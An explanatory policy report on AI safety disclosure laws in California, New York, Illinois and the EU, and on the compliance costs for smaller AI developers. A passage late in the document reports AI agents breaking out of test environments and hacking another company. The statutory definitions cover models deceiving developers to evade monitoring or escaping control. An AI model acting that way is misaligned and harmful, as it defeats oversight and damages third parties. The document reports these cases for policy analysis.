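# AI Safety Disclosure Laws and the Compliance Costs of Smaller Developers

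## What the disclosure laws require and whom they cover

AI safety disclosure laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they test those models for dangerous capabilities and what the tests found. California passed the first one in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains related rules. California's legislators had large companies in mind. They wrote in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that they wanted to warn the public of serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

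A law aimed at the largest firms can still cost smaller ones more in proportion to their revenue, because much of the work behind a safety document is the same whatever the company's size. If that work cost a hypothetical $500,000, it would take 0.1% of yearly revenue at a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.001% at one that takes in $50 billion. Companies outside the law may also end up paying if the covered ones pass paperwork on to them. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups, argues more broadly that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, raise compliance burdens even for small developers with no ties to those states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, even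 though AEI is a free-market think tank.

### Terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws use it as a rough proxy for how capable the model is likely to be. A run of 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier draft of the California bill, estimated that a training run at the bill's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. That figure has probably fallen since, but a developer would still have to train at that scale deliberately.

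Safety testing, in this context, means trying to find out whether a model could do serious damage. Testers may ask it for help with the steps of making a pathogen, or let it loose on a practice network to see whether it can break in unaided. The state laws tie the testing to "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

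- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Biased or merely inaccurate output falls outside the definition.

A safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report is published with a new model and describes that model. The largest developers' reports also summarise the risk assessments. An incident report notifies a state agency that something has gone badly wrong. In a third-party audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework.

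The cost of complying with these laws depends on which expenses are counted. The incremental cost of a law is what a firm spends beyond what it would have spent without the law, so it is lower for a developer that was already testing its models and publishing the results. Some of the cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the firm's size or output. Drafting a framework is mostly a fixed cost, and so is a lawyer's first reading of the statute. Variable costs rise with activity, such as the number of models a firm releases in a year.

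### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

The three states use the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and most of the definitions match word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislature first defined large developers by compute, but an amendment substituted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

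As of the start of December 2026, only California's law is in force, having taken effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and the Illinois act, SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the two most demanding requirements in SB 315 take effect a year later.

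| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit: January 1, 2028) |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership filing and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
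| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The central requirement is a safety framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with, so breaking its own published rules is a violation. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

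Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many laboratories already publish with a model.

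The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework requirement until 2028 but does not delay the transparency report. From January 2027, large developers must therefore summarise assessments they made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice they will use the framework they wrote for California.

Every frontier developer must also report safety incidents, but the statutes define these narrowly. Theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also qualifies. An incident without actual harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent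 risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer may go years without filing a report, but it still needs someone who would recognise an incident and know the deadline.

Large frontier developers must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer, large or small, that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. California and Illinois also require large frontier developers to run a channel through which safety staff can raise concerns anonymously, and to send monthly updates to the person who raised them.

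New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and to pay a fee. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law, and Illinois has a similar clause. Neither statute specifies how to divide the cost. The fee will be proportionate if the agencies divide the cost by revenue, but if they divide it equally, a developer just over the $500 million threshold will pay as much as one a hundred times its size.

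The yearly audit is the duty most likely to be expensive, and so far only Illinois requires it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state as the first to do so. Large developers must hire an auditor from 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, and the two companies must be financially independent of each other. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. California's legislators included an audit duty in an early version of SB 53 but removed it in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The duty may return, because the governor ordered state agencies in September 2026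 to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, as Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California's two newer laws on AI auditors create a voluntary credential and a registry, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

More states may adopt disclosure laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks.

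### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act covers more small developers, because Article 53 applies to any provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

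That upper tier consists of systemic-risk models, which are the Act's most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a model in this class has the same basic duties as Google. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the EU has them submit theirs privately to regulators.

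Both sets of duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, so one with €50 million in sales could in principle be fined 30% of a year's turnover. The Commission has focused on larger providers. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, wrote that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

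### Large, smaller and exempt developers

The state laws sort AI companies into three groups using a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Large frontier developers exceed both. Smaller frontier developers exceed only the compute threshold and have lighter duties. Exempt developers have never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have no direct duties under these laws, whatever their revenue. The table shows the duties of the first two groups.

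| Duty | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, follow and review a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Transparency report: basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Send regular summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
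| Protect whistleblowers and tell safety staff their rights (California, Illinois) | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California, Illinois) | Yes | No |
| File ownership details and pay a fee (New York, Illinois) | Yes | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty for failing to publish or report | Yes | No |

All three statutes impose the publication and reporting duties on "a frontier developer", which covers every developer above the compute threshold, but the penalty clauses name only "a large frontier developer". A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Its clearest legal exposure is to lawsuits from its own employees. In California, employees of any frontier developer can sue if it retaliates against them for raising safety concerns,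 and the court may award attorney's fees.

So the direct burden on this middle group is slight. Most of the seven items in the basic transparency report would appear in an ordinary product announcement, and the notice to safety staff can be a poster on a wall. An argument that the state laws are costly for smaller firms has to rest on the developers just above $500 million, who must meet the full set of requirements, or on indirect effects on firms with few or no obligations.

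"Smaller" also has a narrow meaning here, based on revenue. *More on SB 53*, a critique on Substack, points out that the test counts the whole company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI, so a ten-person laboratory inside a supermarket group could count as large. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sold almost nothing counts as smaller, though it could afford a compliance department far more easily than many firms with customers.

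Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027. From that day, it must have a published framework in California and a current ownership filing to operate a frontier model in New York. Neither state gives newly large developers a grace period, and the 90 days in Illinois apply only to the audit.

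The wording also matters to the many small companies that adapt other people's models. A company that fine-tunes an openly available frontier model has produced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the original training run counts. Under the California and New York definitions, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Illinois's shorter definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably means the same thing, but it is less explicit.

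### How many developers each group holds

No official list of covered developers exists yet. New York and Illinois must each publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, but those filings start in 2027, and California has no equivalent. Until 2027, only outside estimates are available, and they conflict.

Brookings estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. On the same page, it says that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has at least begun to train a frontier model. The second claim is also wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used to train AI models,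 puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and marks that estimate as one of its more precise. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure speculative. Brookings does not name xAI, even though xAI is the best-documented frontier developer.

OpenAI's case shows how uncertain these estimates are. *SB 53 FAQs* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only two developers publicly known to have passed the threshold by mid-2025, but Epoch's estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would mean that GPT-4.5 passed the threshold.

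Epoch AI's model-by-model list dates from mid-2025, and the leading laboratories have released several generations of models since. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, most of which would come from the same few companies. Epoch named seven firms known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. Brookings also lists Anthropic, which makes eight. Some of the eight may not have trained a model above the threshold, and one or two other firms may have, so a fair estimate for the end of 2026 is five to ten large frontier developers.

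No company is publicly known to be a smaller frontier developer. There may be none, because a firm that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run usually has large revenues or a parent company that does. The exceptions would be start-ups that rely on investors' money rather than revenue.

Start-ups have already reached the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch's list of models above it has 33 entries from twelve developers. Two start-ups, Inflection and Mistral, appear there alongside much larger companies, having passed the threshold within about a year of GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that made that scale well known. A run at 10^26 takes ten times as much computing, so start-ups may need longer to reach it, but the cost of a given amount of computing keeps falling.

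Every other AI company is exempt. That includes nearly all start-ups, and firms of any size that build products on somebody else's model.

These numbers will soon be out of date if the thresholds stay the same. Epoch forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 at the start of 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions the state still has to make. A revision could widen or narrow the law's coverage. In SB 53's findings, the legislature promises to spare smaller companies but also warns that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks,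 and that further legislation may then be needed.

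## The work behind a safety disclosure and what it costs

If California extends its law to more developers, the cost to each new company will depend mostly on what it already does. SB 53 sets no standard for how a developer must test a model. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the final text. A company that already tests its models thoroughly has to describe that testing. On a literal reading, a company that hardly tests at all could also comply, but it would have to admit this publicly.

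### From the first test to the audit

By the spring of 2028, every duty in the three state laws will be in force. A large frontier developer that plans to release a model then would start with tests, which its own safety researchers usually run. The simplest are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as virology or software flaws. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and a long task, such as breaking into a practice network. A human-uplift study measures how much the model helps people with a hazardous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that has only a search engine. Red-teamers try to get around the model's safeguards. The developer pays for this work again with every model, though it can reuse the questions and the practice networks.

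The developer may also hire outside evaluators. Their fee is only part of the expense, because staff must also draft a contract, set up secure access to an unreleased model and answer questions about it. Government testers sometimes do some of the evaluation. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluates their models before release.

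Next, the researchers write up the results. A developer that already publishes system cards only has to add any missing required items. The Illinois General Assembly's act also calls for the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which probably means little more than an extra file.

Lawyers then check the draft for missing items and for statements the company could not defend. Large developers can face civil penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the laws excuse statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Lawyers and researchers also decide together what to redact, such as details of a biology test that might help someone make a pathogen. The company must publish a justification for each redaction.

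After the release, somebody has to watch for incidents. The incident report is short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Finding out what happened is the expensive part. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the company needs an engineer and a lawyer it can reach on a weekend. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to build or update a detection process that can meet that deadline.

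The developer must also summarise the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and review its framework at least once a year. Illinois requires an audit as well.

| Task | Who does it | When the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Safety researchers | With each model |
| Work with outside evaluators | Hired specialists, researchers, security staff | With each model, if the developer uses them |
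| Write the transparency report | Researchers | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Review and redact | Lawyers, researchers, security staff | With each published document |
| Watch for incidents | Security staff, a lawyer on call | All year, per firm |
| Investigate and report an incident | Engineers, lawyers | With each incident |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Researchers | Usually every three months, per firm |
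| Review the framework | Researchers, lawyers, senior managers | Every year, per firm, and after any material change |
| Undergo an audit (Illinois) | Outside auditor, compliance staff | Every year, per firm |

Setting this up costs extra in the first year. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide on the legal publishing site JD Supra, recommends that a developer form a working group from its legal, research and security staff, compare its current practice with the statute, draft the framework and then build the new duties into its corporate governance. A company with 200 employees needs the same working group as one with 50,000, but may have to take people off other jobs to form it.

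Developers have some control over the costs that recur with each model. A modified model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the framework must explain how the developer decides what counts as substantial. A company that ships a small update every month could save a good deal by defining the term narrowly, but it would have to publish the definition and follow it.

### Running the tests and disclosing them

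Most disputes about the cost of SB 53 are really about which of these tasks to charge to the law. Suppose a developer would have to spend $3 million a year on testing and $300,000 on writing, legal review and filing. If it already runs the tests but publishes nothing, the law costs it $300,000. If it also publishes a good system card with each model, the law might cost it $100,000. Only a developer that starts from nothing and decides to build a serious testing programme would spend the full $3.3 million, and even then the law would not have forced it to spend most of that sum. (The figures are invented, but the gap between them is the point.)

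Supporters of SB 53 argued that most covered companies were already doing the work it required. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" and said that smaller companies would bear no burden. The law firm ZwillGen, however, warned that the law may require an overhaul of existing transparency and risk policies, because older safety protocols and model cards may not be specific enough and large developers must combine their policies in a single framework.

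SB 53's sponsors and the law firm ZwillGen both have an interest in the answer, since sponsors want a bill to look cheap and law firms sell compliance advice. They also have different tasks in mind. The sponsors are right that a leading laboratory does not need to invent a testing programme because of SB 53, but turning a voluntary policy into a legal document still takes lawyers' time, as ZwillGen says, even when the underlying practice stays the same.

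California's legislators also reduced how much developers have to write. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and finds that SB 53 streamlines both the framework and the transparency report, partly by removing requirements to disclose testing details. Developers must still summarise their assessments and the results, but they have more freedom over how much of the method to explain. This saves effort but makes the summaries harder for outsiders to check.

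The law can still raise the cost of testing indirectly, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a test promised in its voluntary policy because it was in a hurry risked only embarrassment, but now it may face a penalty of up to $1 million. It can change the framework, but it must do so publicly. The law's incremental cost therefore includes the cost of tests that the company would otherwise have dropped under pressure. The risk of a penalty may also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a client to promise less.

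The EU requires testing for systemic-risk models, so a provider that did not test before has to count the testing itself as a cost of the law. This is one reason European cost estimates do not apply directly to California.

### What tests and audits might cost

Neither the Illinois act nor California's official analyses of SB 53 give a cost for tests or audits. The table below shows what some of them would cost under simple assumptions. The quantities and rates are illustrative and do not come from suppliers' quotes. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, a little shorter than an average English word.

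| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 1,000 questions, 5 attempts each, 20,000 tokens per attempt, $10 per million tokens | $1,000 |
| One agent evaluation | 200 tasks, 5 attempts each, 5 million tokens per attempt, $10 per million tokens | $50,000 |
| One human-uplift study | 100 participants, 20 hours each, $50 an hour | $100,000 |
| One outside red-teaming exercise | 10 specialists, 120 hours each, $200 an hour | $240,000 |
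| One Illinois audit | 4 auditors, 400 hours each, $300 an hour | $480,000 |

On these assumptions, an agent evaluation costs fifty times as much as a benchmark because the model works on each task for much longer. Human labour costs more still. The uplift figure covers only the participants' pay, not recruitment or the experts who grade the results. A study in a working biology laboratory would cost far more.

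A developer would run many such tests before a release. Twenty benchmarks, five agent evaluations, two uplift studies and two red-teaming exercises would cost $950,000, not counting the salaries of the researchers who design them. That is one or two percent of the cost of a $50 million to $90 million training run. It would be a much larger share of the budget for a cheaper model, but the American laws cover cheaper models only if their training uses more than 10^26 operations.

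The audit estimate is the least certain, because no developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois act. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, but does not have to rerun the developer's tests, so the work is closer to an inspection of records and management than to a second safety evaluation.

Other provisions raise the price of the audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and such people are expensive. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, set out the auditor's method and list everyone who worked on it. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes, which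 would slow them down. The developer's own staff must also spend time finding records and attending interviews, which the auditor's invoice will not include.

Qualified auditors may be scarce in the first years. Illinois requires audits from January 2028. California must set criteria for its voluntary class of credentialed auditors by May 1, 2027, according to Moses, but its compulsory register of AI auditors does not start until 2029. With five to ten large developers looking for qualified, independent auditors, early fees could be high. Fees should fall if accounting and security firms enter the market, but it is unclear whether many will for so few clients.

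### Official estimates

California's fiscal estimates for SB 53 cover only the state's spending, not developers' costs. The Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated to disclosure.

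Even the state figures fit the final law poorly. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) published them in August 2025 for an earlier version of the bill, which would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required developers to have yearly audits from 2030. The final bill sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and drops the audits. The Senate's September analysis still repeats the Justice Department figures and gives no estimate for the Office of Emergency Services.

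No official estimate of developers' costs seems to be public for the New York or Illinois acts either. Both states bill large developers for the cost of administering the law, and California's numbers give a rough idea of what those fees might be. If one of the two states spent $2 million a year and divided the bill equally among five to ten developers, each would owe $200,000 to $400,000. The real fee could be much lower, because California's figure includes investigations and enforcement.

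The closest official figure for a developer's own paperwork comes from a federal proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, wanted regular reports from any American company or individual that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. It also wanted reports from owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

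The process had two stages. Each quarter, a covered company would send an email listing its relevant activities, including those planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover:

- training activities and the security around them
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, and any measures taken in response
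- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm every quarter, for seven consecutive quarters, that it had nothing to report.

The Bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. With 15 respondents, the average would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. With five, it would be 1,000 hours each, or half a working year.

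The California Justice Department's budget works out at $250,000 per post, including consultants, or $125 an hour for a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, those 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $625,000, or about $42,000 for each of fifteen companies. AI laboratories pay their researchers and lawyers far more than a state agency does, but even at four times the rate, the average would be under $170,000 per company.

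This estimate covers only disclosure, since the proposal required companies to report the results of any relevant red-team tests they had run, but not to run any. The answers would also have been confidential, so companies would have avoided most of the redaction and public-relations work that a published report involves. However, the proposal allowed the Bureau to ask open-ended questions, and SB 53 has no similar provision. The Bureau did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours, and it is unclear whether "new respondents" includes the companies that had already answered a compulsory survey in January 2024. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate of hundreds of hours per company, at a time when these companies were spending tens of millions of dollars or more on a single model.

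Federal law also requires an agency to analyse a rule's effect on small businesses unless it certifies that the rule would not significantly affect many of them. The department's chief counsel for regulation certified this for the Bureau's rule. A business of this kind counted as small if its yearly revenue was at most $47 million, and the Bureau described every company above the rule's thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. It expected the rule to cover more companies as AI advanced, but said that updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

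The certification provides little evidence about whether reporting is harder for a smaller firm, because it rests on the claim that no small firm would be covered. The Bureau did not compare the burden on a company with $100 million in revenue with that on one with $100 billion. SB 53's sponsors rely on the same reasoning when they claim that the law spares small companies. In both cases, the reasoning holds only as long as training at 10^26 operations remains too expensive for small companies.

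The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule appears never to have taken effect, so nobody has been able to check the 5,000-hour figure against experience. A tracker of federal regulations lists the rule as a proposal, with no final version. The rule implemented President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes that order as "now-repealed".

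### SB 53's first year

The first year of SB 53 has produced little evidence on cost. No developer is publicly known to have reported its compliance costs. The yearly reports that the law requires from state agencies will cover incidents, whistleblower complaints and the law's definitions, so they will not count developers' published frameworks and transparency reports or compare them with earlier versions.

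Much of the material in a safety disclosure would have existed without the laws. Twenty leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law are the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something authorities can monitor and enforce. But the Carnegie Endowment found in July 2025 that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards, and about what they put in them. Publishing regularly is a new cost for companies that had not been doing so.

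The clearest addition to developers' work is the duty to report on internal use of their models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no major developer in July 2025 published risk assessments for models that it used only internally. An early draft of SB 53 would have made those assessments public, but the final law requires large developers to send summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. This may be the largest piece of new work and, because the summaries are confidential, the one outsiders know least about.

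A dispute over one of OpenAI's models shows how a framework can create legal costs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The new model had reached that risk level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

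Before SB 53, a loosely worded sentence in a voluntary policy was mostly a public relations problem. Now it can lead to an accusation of lawbreaking, so a company has good reason to pay lawyers to check its framework line by line. No penalty over the episode is publicly known. The advocacy group ARI had predicted roughly this kind of enforcement in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), complaining that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance and so leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The lack of routine inspections keeps developers' yearly costs down, but a developer's bill may be small for years and then jump when somebody makes an allegation.

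When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If an autonomous attack on another company doesn't meet the threshold, filing reports must have cost companies close to nothing so far. They still had to investigate, but they would have done so without SB 53.

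That could change soon. OpenAI has asked California to toughen the law, which suggests that the present duties are not a heavy burden for a company of its size, but does not show what a smaller competitor could afford. The state agencies' recommendations on compulsory verification were due on November 16, 2026, and were also to cover broader incident reporting and auditors embedded in companies. Moses argues that such outside checks are needed because developers underestimate threats in their own risk reports and leave out important information, including about rogue AI systems.

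The cost of compliance depends partly on how officials apply the current statute. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how much detail safety frameworks should include and how to sort through information about incidents. They also want the state to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring more detail would add little work at a laboratory that already keeps full records of its tests, but researchers at one that keeps informal notes would have to start documenting their work on every model as they do it.

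## Widely quoted cost figures and what they measure

Critics of AI regulation often quote larger numbers than the ones above. Most are forecasts, and none measures the cost of publishing a safety framework or a transparency report.

| Figure | What it covers | Kind of firm |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of an AI system's cost | Yearly cost of the EU's planned rules for high-risk AI products | An average firm with a hypothetical €170,000 system |
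| €31 billion over five years | The 17% applied to all AI investment in the EU | The whole economy |
| Up to €400,000 | First-year cost of a quality management system and the approval of one product | A company with 100 employees |
| $600,000, then $100,000 a year | EU rules for one high-risk system | Any provider of such a system |
| $344,000 per deployment | Compliance for autonomous-driving projects | One start-up |
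| $16,000 a year | California's privacy and cybersecurity rules | A small business |

### The 17% figure

The 17% figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The European Commission ordered the study from two consultancies and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, while it was drafting the AI Act. The study concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines by use and which can include software that screens job applicants or the AI in a medical device.

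The study covers five requirements: suitable training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Renda and colleagues imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the minutes each task would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. That came to about 343 hours, or €10,977. They added €18,300 for extra data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time employee. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the development cost. Record-keeping and information for users, the two requirements most like disclosure, made up €8,017 of that, less than 5% of the development cost.

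The estimate could be too low. Experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and Renda and colleagues left out legal advice, for which they found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes a firm does none of the required work already. When Renda and colleagues allowed for existing practice, the average fell to 11% by 2025. They assumed information technology, the best-prepared sector, would save half the cost, which would bring its figure down to about 8.6%.

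Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show whether small firms pay proportionally more, because the method assumes that every developer pays the same percentage. The study treats a €340,000 system as two €170,000 units with twice the compliance cost. Applying the 17% to a $50 million training run would give a compliance bill of $8.6 million a year, but only because of this assumption.

The figure doesn't cover the EU's own rules for frontier models either. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models only after the Commission's 2021 proposal.

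### The cost of a quality management system

The study's most informative estimates about small firms are for quality management systems, which are documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a company's products. Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, estimated the costs for a company with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. If the company had no such system, it would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get the product approved, and then €71,400 a year. If it only had to upgrade an existing system, the initial cost would be €117,750 to €174,800. Six of the eleven survey respondents at the workshop considered Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

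To adapt the numbers to smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs were fixed and the other half grew with the number of employees. They treated yearly costs as entirely fixed, since even a tiny company needs an annual audit and somebody to run the system. Their formula gives the following first-year costs for a company that starts without a system.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
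|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

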